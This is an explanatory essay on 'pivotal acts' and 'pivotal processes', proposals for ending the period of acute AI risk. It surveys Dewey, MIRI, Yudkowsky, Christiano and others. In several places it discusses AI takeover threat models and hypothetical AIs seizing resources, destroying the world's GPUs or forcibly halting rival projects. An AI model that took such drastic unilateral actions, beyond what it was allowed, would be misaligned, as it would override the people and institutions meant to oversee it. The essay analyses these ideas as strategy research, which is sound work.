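# Pivotal Acts and Pivotal Processes: Using AI to End the Period of Acute AI Risk

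## Why one safe AI would not be enough

Even if a careful developer learned how to build a powerful AI safely, somebody else could still build an unsafe one. Pivotal acts and pivotal processes are two proposed ways to prevent this. A pivotal act is, roughly, one decisive action by one actor, usually with the help of a powerful AI, after which nobody can build an AI that destroys humanity. A pivotal process reaches the same result through the work of many people, companies and states.

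Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, or better. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

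An AI is aligned if it pursues what its operators intend and misaligned if it pursues something else. Training can produce misalignment because developers reward a system for results that only approximate what they want, and a capable system may find a way to earn the reward that they didn't anticipate. Good behaviour in training doesn't show that a system is aligned, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour there, and some of them would produce quite different behaviour after deployment. Rendall and colleagues worry most that a superintelligence with a wrong goal could harm people as a by-product of pursuing it, for instance by using up resources they need.

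People still disagree about how likely any of this is. Rendall and colleagues take the danger very seriously, but they quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The case for pivotal acts holds only if the risk is at least substantial and comes back with every new developer.

### The acute risk period

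The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could soon build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, and nothing reliably prevents it. The period ends when something reliably prevents anyone from building such an AI. The first safe AGI would not do this by its existence alone, because other actors could still build a dangerous one.

Whether the period has already begun depends on what counts as "soon" and whose forecast one believes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a 10 November post for the AI Futures Project, predicts that an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz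 puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Experts' forecasts vary far more widely than these two. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, while a few writers hold that AGI is already here.

Suppose one company builds an AGI that does what its operators intend, and the company has good grounds for believing that it does. This does not make a rival's AGI safe, and the rival may be six months behind, with a different training method and less patience. Publishing the company's method would help, but a safe method may well require more time, money or skill than a careless one. Rivals who think that the winner takes everything have a reason not to use it. Rendall and colleagues expect a contest between the United States and China to lower safety standards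 for this reason.

The number of rivals also tends to grow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describes how the spread of AI increases the number of dangerous actors, even when the AI systems that spread are of little direct use for doing harm but can help with AI research. When such a system spreads, more groups can work at the frontier, and an agreement to pause becomes harder to reach because more parties have to keep it. So a well-behaved AI can add to the danger if it is good at research and its owner cannot keep it from spreading.

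An AI's owner can lose control of it through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train an automated AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Anyone who has the weights can train the network further, for purposes its original developer would not have allowed.

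A safe AI might be able to protect everybody against some kinds of attack. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because they think some technologies, especially biological ones, are much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. Defence may be easier in other fields. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from an attacker with a superintelligence. But a defence against one kind of attack does not stop other kinds, and the safe AI's owner would have to maintain it against every newcomer.

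Even if this defence worked reliably against everyone, it would not show that building a safe AI is enough. The owner would have ended the acute risk period by using the AI to change what everyone else could bring about. People who propose pivotal acts and processes are asking what that use could be.

### Dewey's four ways out

Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford, was working on this question some years before MIRI set out its own answer. His slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014), sketch how an accident might unfold. Someone unintentionally misuses a system with extremely powerful inference and planning. The system then improves itself, acquires resources and protects itself, because these help with almost any goal. The side-effects become global as it spreads its infrastructure and neutralises threats. A single use of such a system might go well, but Dewey thought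 an accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses.

Dewey (2015), in the book chapter *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considers a world in which AI can become superintelligent very quickly (a "fast takeoff") and each project developing AI carries some risk of existential catastrophe. In that world, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

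If each project independently causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of survival is about 36% after 20 projects and about 8% after 50. If better safety work halves the risk to 2.5% per project, those chances rise to about 60% and 28%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but the chance of survival still approaches zero as the number of projects grows.

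How far one should trust this depends on two assumptions, that the risk per project stays roughly constant and that the projects are independent. Neither is safe. If the first project carries a 10% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the chance of survival never drops below about 81%, however many projects follow. The world would then get out of the risk period by learning, with no decisive act by anybody. Or suppose there is an even chance that the whole technology is harmless and all the worry was a mistake. Then survival cannot fall below 50%, because in half of the possible worlds no project was ever dangerous. (That is some comfort about the odds, and none at all to people living in the other half.)

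The exponential argument depends on new projects continuing to appear without their risk falling away. Dewey had reason to expect this, because solving what he called the control problem is extra work on top of building the AI, and he thought many projects might be unable or unwilling to do the work a robust solution requires. His argument would be much weaker if everybody adopted a safety method that took little extra work, but nobody yet knows whether safety will be that easy.

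Any strategy for ending the period therefore has to work in a world with such projects in it. Dewey also wanted it to survive the involvement of governments, which might nationalise AI projects, regulate them or restrict them. He saw two resources to draw on: the abilities of powerful AI itself, and the incentives and powers that governments have to reduce the risk. Four classes of strategy seemed to him plausible:

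- International coordination, in which states jointly bring the dangerous projects under control.
- A sovereign AI, which acts on its own authority to keep the world safe.
- An AI-empowered project, in which people keep the decisions and use AI as their instrument.
- Some other decisive technological advantage, strong enough to do the job without AGI.

The usual picture of a pivotal act is close to the AI-empowered project, while a pivotal process has more in common with international coordination. Dewey claimed only that each class could plausibly end the risk. He had been more cautious in his 2014 slides, where he judged that planning and carrying out a complete solution was probably too hard because too little information was available. He instead recommended gradual work that would leave future people better informed about the danger, better coordinated, and better equipped with technical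 knowledge about safety.

### MIRI's strategic background of 2017

In 2017 the senior staff of MIRI reconsidered how far off AGI was. They concluded, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), that short timelines were more likely than they had thought. That December MIRI (2017) published an appeal for donations with a section headed "Strategic background", which became a standard statement of why the world might need something like a pivotal act. MIRI worked backwards. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked what the likeliest way to that outcome was, and put the same question to each answer until it came to something that people could do at once. In outline, the chain runs:

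1. Humanity reaches a good long-run future, about which it can at present say very little with confidence.
2. Before that comes a stable period, in which people gain the knowledge and judgement to choose such a future well.
3. Before the stable period, the acute risk period has to end.
4. Some risk-reducing technology ends it.
5. AGI systems working on limited tasks develop that technology.
6. For this, developers build a "minimal aligned AGI".
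7. The developers have a lead over their competitors and run their project properly, and they understand in detail how their system works.
8. Leading researchers have steered the field early on towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align.

The order of the first three items matters most. MIRI expected that people would make irreversible decisions about the far future catastrophically badly under strong time pressure. It therefore separated ending the danger, which has to happen soon, from deciding what humanity wants in the long run, which can wait until the time pressure is gone. The early AGI has to help only with ending the danger, which is much less demanding than understanding everything that people value.

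MIRI's strategy relied on AGI because MIRI expected it to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. MIRI reasoned that if people can use early AGI safely at all, a project should be able to use it to automate a fairly small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering, and that those tasks would be enough to end the period. This is a more detailed version of Dewey's AI-empowered project. MIRI wanted the project to have strong security, secrecy about research results, a commitment to the common good, and a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. It also wanted "trustworthy command". A reply under a later post about the strategy explained that this meant everyone in the chain of command understands how dangerous the work is, and non-technical managers cannot interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project.

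That is a lot to ask of one organisation, and in 2017 MIRI did not believe that any project met all the conditions, though it saw ways that projects might come to meet them. It also thought that other, less likely paths to a good outcome deserved some of the world's effort. By 2025, Barnett and Scher of its governance team were arguing for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI.

In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected two misreadings of the 2017 text. At least two people had taken its eight points as MIRI's own plan to build an AGI and end the acute risk period with it. MIRI had no such plan, and Bensinger wrote in another discussion that it "isn't an AGI shop". MIRI's own research belonged to the last item on the list, where it hoped to help future developers choose designs they could align. The list as a whole described what MIRI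 would be least surprised to see happen in the world, assuming things turn out well.

Because the claim is conditional on success, it compares the routes to success without estimating how likely success is. MIRI could consistently believe that most good futures come about through an AGI working on limited tasks and that a good future was improbable. To refute the list, a critic has to identify a more likely route, because showing that one of its steps is unlikely to happen is not enough.

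The other mistake was about the word "minimal", which MIRI used to describe the system's capabilities. At least two readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", or thought that MIRI was recommending a weak system as a substitute for a reliable one. On that reading, developers should do the least safety work they can get away with and then deploy at once, which is close to the opposite of what MIRI meant. MIRI meant that developers should make alignment their first priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and give it no more ability than it needs to end the acute risk period, because each further capability is one more thing to align and one more place where the design can fail. MIRI added this correction to its original post as well. Bensinger also didn't want anyone to rely on the system's weakness for protection. He wrote that a good plan should work, or at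 least fail safely, if the system turns out a lot smarter than its developers intended.

Even a minimally capable AGI must be able to develop a technology that could end the acute risk period. MIRI did not specify how capable that AGI would have to be. It referred to "a number of plausible future technologies" that could end the period, but named none of them. Until someone names one, it is hard to say what capabilities its development would require, or how difficult an AGI with those capabilities would be to align.

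## What counts as a pivotal act

Anyone who wants to name such a technology needs a test that separates acts that change humanity's prospects from merely useful ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote one in *Pivotal act*, an article for the online encyclopaedia Arbital, whose text the discussion forum LessWrong now hosts. He reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

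The billion-year criterion rules out effects that fade. Most good deeds, even very large ones, will make no difference by then, but whether humanity survived the arrival of superintelligence will still matter. The entry also gives a more practical definition, which treats the future as a game humanity can win or lose. Pivotal acts are then good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". A win is a future that achieves nearly all of its potential value, and a loss is one that achieves almost none. Because drastically raising the probability of a win is enough, an act can be pivotal even if humanity later loses.

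### Why the term has a guard

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. He is thinking of people who present a project as important for humanity's survival and, when shown that it matters less than it seemed, fall back on saying that it could still be "relevant". The trouble with this defense is that an ingenious person can make almost anything relevant to almost anything else.

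Suppose a funder who worries about extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher who wants a grant, and wants to write a paper he knows he can finish, proposes one on self-driving vehicles and unemployment among truck drivers. He could connect this to extinction by arguing that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. No step in this argument is absurd, but world growth and relations between countries have many other causes, so the paper is unlikely to make much difference to the risk of extinction.

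This makes the guard easier to check, because one can ask whether the act adds a little to something that many other things also contribute to, or brings about something that would otherwise not exist. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody would need such a rough test if people could put solid numbers on how much each project improves the odds, but he doubts that they can. He also thinks the most important problems are often neglected because they are frightening to start on, and that people who are allowed to count indirect relevance will drift towards research that universities would have done anyway.

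The entry originally used "pivotal" for bad events as well as good ones, so building an AI that destroys the world counted as a pivotal event. If someone asked how hard pivotal events are to bring about, the answer depended mostly on whether ways of killing everybody were included, since destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. Researchers usually wanted to discuss the good events but had no short name for them. The entry changed in late 2021 to match how people already used the word. "Pivotal" now refers only to good events, the bad ones are called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both.

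The LessWrong writer Raemon traces the term's spread in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. The Arbital entry dates from 2015, but Raemon only started hearing people discuss it in 2020, and it caught on quickly after a series of MIRI conversations was published in 2021. Raemon thinks most people picked up the meaning from context and never read the entry. One reader of the post complained that Yudkowsky could not make a usage rude just by declaring it so. Another said that "pivotal act" lends itself to exaggeration, and that a duller term, like "gigayear benefit", would have needed less protection from misuse. The second reader is probably right, but it is too late to change the term.

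### Yudkowsky's cases

The guard matters most for proposals that look impressive. One example is an AI so tightly confined that it can output only proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems its operators chose beforehand. A program checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem has a proof. This is a very safe way to use a powerful AI, but Yudkowsky judges it not pivotal. The AI could greatly advance mathematics, which helps with alignment research, but mathematics is one of those large pools. A new proof would not immediately change the position of rival AI projects. His verdict is provisional because it assumes nobody has thought of a way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. If someone did, he writes, MIRI would make such an AI a high priority.

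In Yudkowsky's main positive example, an AI uploads fifty human researchers by scanning their brains and running them as software. The AI is not allowed to model human minds in great detail, but it can build molecular machines and work out how to scan and run a brain without simulating a whole one as a test. The uploads run at 10,000 times normal speed, so the researchers live through a century in less than four days, and a six-month lead over the nearest rival gives them 5,000 years. They may still fail to solve the alignment problem, but he counts the act as pivotal because they were in a rushed race on equal terms and now have practically unlimited time to check their work. The act also passes the test about pools, since there would have been no uploads without the AI.

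Yudkowsky does not count curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis, or making a billion dollars on the stock market as pivotal acts. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives, but it doesn't qualify because somebody could still build a dangerous AI the following month.

Whether making people more intelligent counts as a pivotal act depends on how well the method works. It is pivotal if the best enhanced people are clearly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest people today. A gene therapy that brings everybody up to an IQ of at least 120 is borderline. A very expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very smart doesn't count. The intelligence of the smartest people seems to matter more than the average, presumably because they would have to solve the alignment problem.

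The other borderline case is a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why he considers it borderline. The classification is a little odd, because his list of potential pivotal acts includes using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences, even if only temporarily, and a government that did this would have the same effect. Presumably he doubts whether a government would succeed, since inspectors can miss a secret project and a later government can relax the rules. A world government could also become a tyranny that nobody can remove, and would then fail the requirement that a pivotal act be good.

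Which acts count as pivotal affects what sort of AI to build. It is easy to make something safe if it doesn't have to perform a pivotal act. Google Maps is safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Yudkowsky thinks it is hard to find a pivotal act that could be done by a limited AI much safer to build than one without limits, because most interesting tasks turn out to need general intelligence.

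### The deck of cards

To show how large a change has to be, Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, such as chess programs or voice assistants. The aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a win and a black ace is a loss, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game.

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal card is one that changes the aces in a deck from 10% red to 90% red, in a game the player wins if a red ace comes first. If a deck of 100 cards has one red ace and nine black ones, the chance of winning is 10%, because each ace is equally likely to come first. Replacing eight of the black aces with red ones raises that chance to 90%. The pivotal card does not end the game, but it makes a win much more likely. Yudkowsky compares this shift to the hoped-for result of uploading the researchers.

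The other ninety cards don't affect the odds. If someone removes fifty of them, the first ace comes sooner, but it is still red one time in ten. Dealing more slowly doesn't change the odds either. At one card a year, the first ace comes after about nine years on average, and dealing 1% slower delays it by about a month but leaves the chance of a win at 10%. Yudkowsky uses this comparison to answer people who argue that companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI because that is what customers want. Voice assistants are like the cards that aren't aces, and dealing more of them doesn't stop anyone from reaching an ace later.

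There might also be a Joker that permanently stops all aces from appearing. With one added to the original deck, eleven cards can end the game. The Joker comes first about 9% of the time, the red ace about 9%, and a black ace about 82%. The Joker rules out the red ace as well as the black ones, and Yudkowsky counts it as astronomically significant but "not necessarily good".

Yudkowsky writes that a card raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. With eight billion people alive, that one percentage point is worth 80 million lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. So an act can fall well short of being pivotal and still be among the best things anyone could do. He does not say where the threshold lies between one and eighty percentage points.

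The comparison also assumes that the mix of red and black aces stays the same during the deal. If people can turn black aces red between cards, slower dealing does improve the odds, by an amount that depends on how fast they can turn them.

### Stopping rivals

Raemon wrote the post because people were using "pivotal act" for things that only delay AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter answered that such a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan for using the extra time to win. If the second plan needs six years, an act that delays AGI by six years is enough. Without a second plan, the act must let people delay AGI for as long as they turn out to need. The commenter preferred these open-ended acts because predictions that people will manage something unprecedented within a fixed number of years so often fail.

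Another commenter proposed delaying AGI for ten years and solving alignment in the meantime. This commenter thought alignment should be much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but not so easy that a company could solve it within a six-month lead. This plan at least includes both a delay and something to accomplish during it. When Raemon had pointed out to people in person that a delay needs this second part, they seemed not to have thought of it.

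Many people use "pivotal act" to mean shutting down all rival AI projects, for instance by destroying computing hardware. Even Andrew Critch, who criticizes such plans, has used the term in roughly this way. Johannes C. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains of a cruder misreading, that a pivotal act means some dystopian version of deploying an AGI to take over the world.

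Stopping rivals is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pivotal act in the strict sense. The fifty uploaded researchers improve humanity's chances even if rival projects continue, and a shutdown fails the strict test if it doesn't last. A comment under Mayer's post considers a plan in which an AI shows governments how much worse it could have done, so that they won't later change their minds, and then carries out a halt. The commenter expected governments that had just watched an "almost AI takeover" to start building AGI themselves, believing that others were rushing it and that they could do better. The commenter thought the plan probably had less than a 10% chance of working as intended and did not count it as a pivotal act.

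In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg argues that even a permanent shutdown might not buy much time. He makes his assumptions as favourable as he can. A group of people keep improving a method for enhancing their own intelligence, and as a precaution they give each new version to only a quarter of the group. They then build a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes all pressure from competing projects. It also keeps everybody calm and sane, and ensures that any later AI will aim at exactly the goal they choose. By majority vote, the group can strip members of their votes or launch a sovereign AI in Dewey's sense. There is already a popular design for a sovereign AI, in which nobody has found a serious fault, and the group plans to study it for a very long time.

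Then the members with the newest enhancement discover that it has changed their values. The others could notice at any moment and take away their votes, leaving them no say in how the sovereign AI is set up, even over things that only they care about. Launching at once would risk a hidden flaw in the design, but they may well prefer that risk to waiting. They are a quarter of the voters, so they need only a little over a third of the rest to win, and they are the most capable and probably the most persuasive people in the group. They also have an honest argument for haste, because the next enhancement might change people's values too.

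A hidden flaw is a realistic worry. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This version, which uses a kind of parliament, gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. The flaw went unnoticed for many years even though the proposal was fairly prominent. People clever enough to build the limited AI would not necessarily spot such a flaw in time. Cederborg notes that putting a man on the moon takes quite different skills from predicting what the moon programme will do to society.

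Cederborg admits that this is one constructed scenario and that every added detail makes it less likely. He needs only one plausible case to refute the claim that people can safely leave the study of an AI's ultimate goals until after the rivals are gone. It doesn't show how often things would go this way. The scenario also depends heavily on the rule that a majority may launch a sovereign AI whenever it likes. Had the founders instructed the limited AI to refuse any launch for the first thousand years, nobody could have gained by rushing, though there might be a similar rush when the thousand years ended. His other example doesn't require enhanced humans. A launch requires two-thirds of the vote in a referendum, and a majority that has the votes today is slowly shrinking, so it has the same reason to act before it loses the power to do so.

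The post also started an argument about the definition. Its original title said that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy a lot of time, and the commenter johnswentworth objected that something that doesn't buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Martin Randall answered with Arbital's example of the uploaded researchers, which counts as pivotal although they might fail, and johnswentworth agreed with him. Cederborg changed the title anyway, for the better reason that Yudkowsky's definition requires a good event and the post's limited AI may not be one. That AI makes extinction by a rival's AI impossible, but it also makes it more likely that somebody will successfully build an AI with a terrible goal, which could be worse than extinction.

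Whether an act is pivotal depends on how it turns out, so its planners can intend it to be pivotal but may not be able to know in advance whether it will be.

### The objection that the break is false

One commenter under Raemon's post objected to the concept itself, arguing that the term draws an artificial line between pivotal acts and all other actions and nudges people towards heroic plans. The commenter thought that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A commando raid on the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but engineers make reactors safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to another. The commenter also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

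On this view, using the term replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. It may be more useful to ask what already pushes developers towards safety, and how to strengthen it, than to think up a satisfying, specific story about nanobots that destroy computer chips. For example, developers might come to want alignment for commercial reasons if aligned systems perform better. The commenter did not claim that this would be enough.

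People who divide acts into weak and pivotal can come to divide AI systems in the same way. *Continuity Assumptions* describes a "Discrete World", in which weak systems are harmless but can't help with alignment, while strong systems could help but will kill everybody by default if they are unaligned. Weak acts fall into the first category and pivotal acts into the second. In such a world, evidence and techniques from the weak category usually don't carry over to the strong one. Sorting everything into these two categories assumes an abrupt change between them, and that assumption needs its own defence.

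A defender of the term replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads to a good future without major deliberate actions. The defender argued that nobody can use rules of thumb about complex systems to determine whether this case is the exception, and that the lack of past examples proves little because AGI is new and has causes and effects of its own. The defender also thought that the tidy problem only looks harder because it is concrete, and that a vague plan feels more hopeful because nobody has yet had to face its difficulties.

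The defender is right about the rules of thumb, and we can learn very little about what an AGI would do from three billion years without one. But the defender mostly asserts that there is no smooth path, which is the point in dispute. The objector thought that smooth paths exist, and that the pressures towards safety could become strong enough without any event that people would recognise as important at the time. The objector also denied having said that heroism never works, explaining that the claim was that most of the safety comes from elsewhere.

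Some of the disagreement is only about the word "act". Doing any series of steps in order is also a single act, and Yudkowsky's definition doesn't limit how many people take part, so a thousand regulators could together perform a pivotal act in his sense. In practice, though, people nearly always picture one actor with one powerful AI.

Raemon did not defend all-or-nothing thinking, and suggested that people who dislike it should drop the term rather than weaken its meaning. Raemon wanted to keep the requirement that a plan get the world out of the acute risk period, since many plans that sound helpful don't, even when combined. The objector agreed that it is worth asking what safe outcome a plan is supposed to reach, but the two still disagreed about whether many small changes can add up to enough.

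In the card game, how much gradual safety work helps depends on how soon an ace is likely to come. Suppose each year's card has a one-in-ten chance of being an ace, the red share starts at 10%, and ordinary safety work raises it by one percentage point a year until it reaches 90%. The overall chance of a win is then about 19%. If only one card in a hundred is an ace, the same work brings the chance to about 65%. No single year's work is pivotal in either case, but the slower game usually leaves time for decades of work before the first ace. Some people expect dangerous AI to arrive soon and suddenly. They think they are in the faster game, so they look for a single act that would change the odds all at once.

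## Whether a weak and therefore safe AI could do it

The most comfortable kind of pivotal act would need only an AI too weak to hurt anybody. Such an act, called a weak pivotal act, would let developers put off most of the alignment problem until they were no longer rushed. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists, and he explains why in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of more than forty reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.

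He uses "weak" to mean passively safe, or unable to do harm whatever the system might try. A sponge is passively safe, but he thinks any AI able to perform a pivotal act resembles the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless the design actively prevents it.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky spreads the argument over several points of his list. Put in order, it has four premises:

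1. Other actors catch up soon. Two years after the leading developer could destroy the world with its AI, he estimates, five more could. The chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms.
2. Somebody therefore has to stop them while only a few actors have AGI. The leader's own restraint doesn't help, because a rival can build what the leader declined to build.
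3. Stopping them takes great power over the world. The rivals don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them.
4. An AI that can supply this power is dangerous unless somebody has aligned it. It has to solve problems that people couldn't solve, and weakness can no longer be what keeps it safe.

A weak pivotal act would have to use an AI too weak to be dangerous, yet still prevent any other AGI from being built a year later. It would also have to be something people can't do today without AI. Yudkowsky holds that nothing meets all these conditions. He offers no proof, but says there is no reason such an act should exist and that people have looked for one without success.

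He gives more support for the claim that powerful systems are dangerous. One of his reasons is that training a system for one ability also gives it related ones. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but is unable to drive blue ones, because any method that training finds for driving red cars will also work for blue ones. A developer might get a system that is able to drive blue cars and refuses to, but its safety would then depend on alignment.

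Yudkowsky also knows of no pivotal act that an AI could perform using only a harmless level of skill, trained over millions of attempts in a cheap, safe setting. Developers can't rehearse a task that large, because each failure would be expensive and other people would notice. The system would therefore have to succeed at something far outside its training, and he expects a system that can do this to have many other abilities its developers never trained.

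### The GPU example and the low bar

Yudkowsky illustrates how much power he has in mind with the example of destroying all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). He says that this is a stand-in and that he doesn't advocate it. It would be a poor choice for a real plan because the AI would have to act in a very complicated open environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align.

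He uses a stand-in because every act he knows of that would work is outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will discuss without outrage. If he named a real candidate, people would argue about whether he was a monster. So he names an act that he calls a mild overestimate of the power required, and asks whether each alignment proposal could align a system capable of it. Many proposals fail immediately, because the system either couldn't do something that large or wouldn't be easy to align if it could.

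Readers can't examine the act he has in mind. He has said only that aligning an AI to do it would be easier and that it would be just as unwelcome politically. His argument would be weaker if the act needed far less power than his example, and readers have to take his word that the example only mildly overestimates the power needed.

Yudkowsky's standard for success is much lower than people tend to assume. He would accept an AI that carries out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for proof that the AI is safe, or for it to share all human values. He thinks anyone who could get that far could get the chance below 5% with slightly more effort, because nearly all the difficulty is in getting away from the near-certainty that everyone dies. He also doesn't claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably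 build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

With this low bar, Yudkowsky can answer critics who accuse him of demanding perfection, but it also makes his position easier to challenge. If a 40% risk of a billion deaths is acceptable, critics don't need to find an act that a passively safe AI could perform. They only need to find one that could be performed by an AI weak enough to keep that risk below 50%, and Yudkowsky's sponge example doesn't cover such intermediate systems.

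*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, judged the list. The claims that most divided them included the steps in this argument: that developers can't cooperate to avoid AGI, that a weak system isn't enough, that there are no weak pivotal acts, and that a pivotal act means running an AI in a dangerous regime.

### Control of the hardware

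The claim that others catch up soon looks weakest if governments can control the chips. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, raised this possibility in a 2021 written conversation with Yudkowsky in which they compared AI with nuclear weapons. Ngo imagined a pessimist of the 1930s predicting that, thirty years after the first bomb, anyone could build one in the back yard. He admitted that he couldn't have refuted this at the time. The prediction was wrong partly because of details that nobody could have used in a plan beforehand, such as how hard it is to enrich uranium. Ngo thought computing power might be a similar obstacle for AI, though he expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful.

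Yudkowsky agreed that a narrow supply chain for chips might make control more feasible. But he thought AI lacked several of the features that had helped with the bomb. Not every country can mine uranium, and the great powers had no interest in letting the weapons spread. More powerful bombs also didn't make their owners richer, whereas he expected more powerful AI to produce growing "streams of gold" until, at some threshold nobody had marked, it destroyed the world. He also worried that better software could reduce the hardware AGI needed.

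Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had made AI 44 times more efficient over seven years. At that rate, a system that needs, say, 100,000 chips today would need about 2,300 in seven years and about 50 in fourteen. A government can watch a few buildings that hold 100,000 chips each much more easily than it can find everybody who owns 50.

Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could keep AGI locked up for seven years of such progress if they controlled all the training chips and AGI were otherwise like nuclear weapons. He worried more about a sudden change of method, like the arrival of deep learning, after which governments would have to control individual GPUs.

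They might have to do that anyway if Steven Byrnes is right. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes takes the human brain's computation as an upper bound and concludes that one ordinary gaming GPU would probably be enough for human-level AGI at human speed. Yudkowsky's estimate is lower, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was orders of magnitude higher than Byrnes's. Byrnes also addresses the objection that the first AGIs will need the world's largest computer clusters, and that these early systems are the ones that should concern us. Both figures affect who catches up, because the size of the first systems determines whether governments can control them at the start, and the minimum hardware eventually needed determines how long that control can last.

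So hardware control could extend Yudkowsky's two years considerably, perhaps to a decade or more. This still fits his premise that restraint by powerful actors only delays the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere. But a decade is long enough to make some acts worthwhile that would be useless with a two-year lead.

### A crowd of safe AIs

Even if rivals catch up, somebody has to stop them only if their AIs could do irreparable harm. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided and doubts that one decisive intervention is needed. He argues that aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be pivotal by itself. They could speed up alignment research, show people convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up what he calls the "free energy",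 the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

*Success without dignity* adds a possible reason for optimism. It may turn out to be cheap and easy to make AIs of roughly human level do what their operators intend. Such AIs could then greatly outnumber the misaligned ones and give people a large, capable workforce for dealing with them.

The best reply on Yudkowsky's side is that superior numbers don't help much where attack is easier than defence. A defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs to get through only one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem. Seth Herd (2024) describes a worse version in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* In his scenario, every AGI obeys its owner, nobody performs a pivotal act, and AGIs spread. The owners then face a prisoner's dilemma that they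 play only once, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd finds this outcome frighteningly likely, though not inevitable.

A comment under *Boundaries, Part 2* reports Eli Tyre's view that people could increase safety a little at a time, as long as each gain gives them enough time to make the next. That works if AI improves gradually, but not if it goes from harmless to overwhelming within months.

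### Whether states could supply the power

Stopping every rival takes great power, but that power needn't come from an AI. States already have police, armies, and control over what crosses their borders. Christiano points out that in many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI company gains overwhelming force and then uses it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Governments could adopt the same policy by ordinary means. He admits that this would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. He also thinks that preferring the AI route would take extreme confidence about the details of politics, and he doubts that Yudkowsky can justify that confidence.

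Strictly speaking, this objection doesn't give an example of a weak pivotal act, because Yudkowsky's conditions exclude anything that people could do today without AI. If states can end the danger unaided, his claim still holds but matters much less. A harder case for him is one where states can't end the danger now but could with modest help from a weak AI. For instance, the AI might supply evidence that changes officials' minds. It would not need any power over the world, because the states would provide that.

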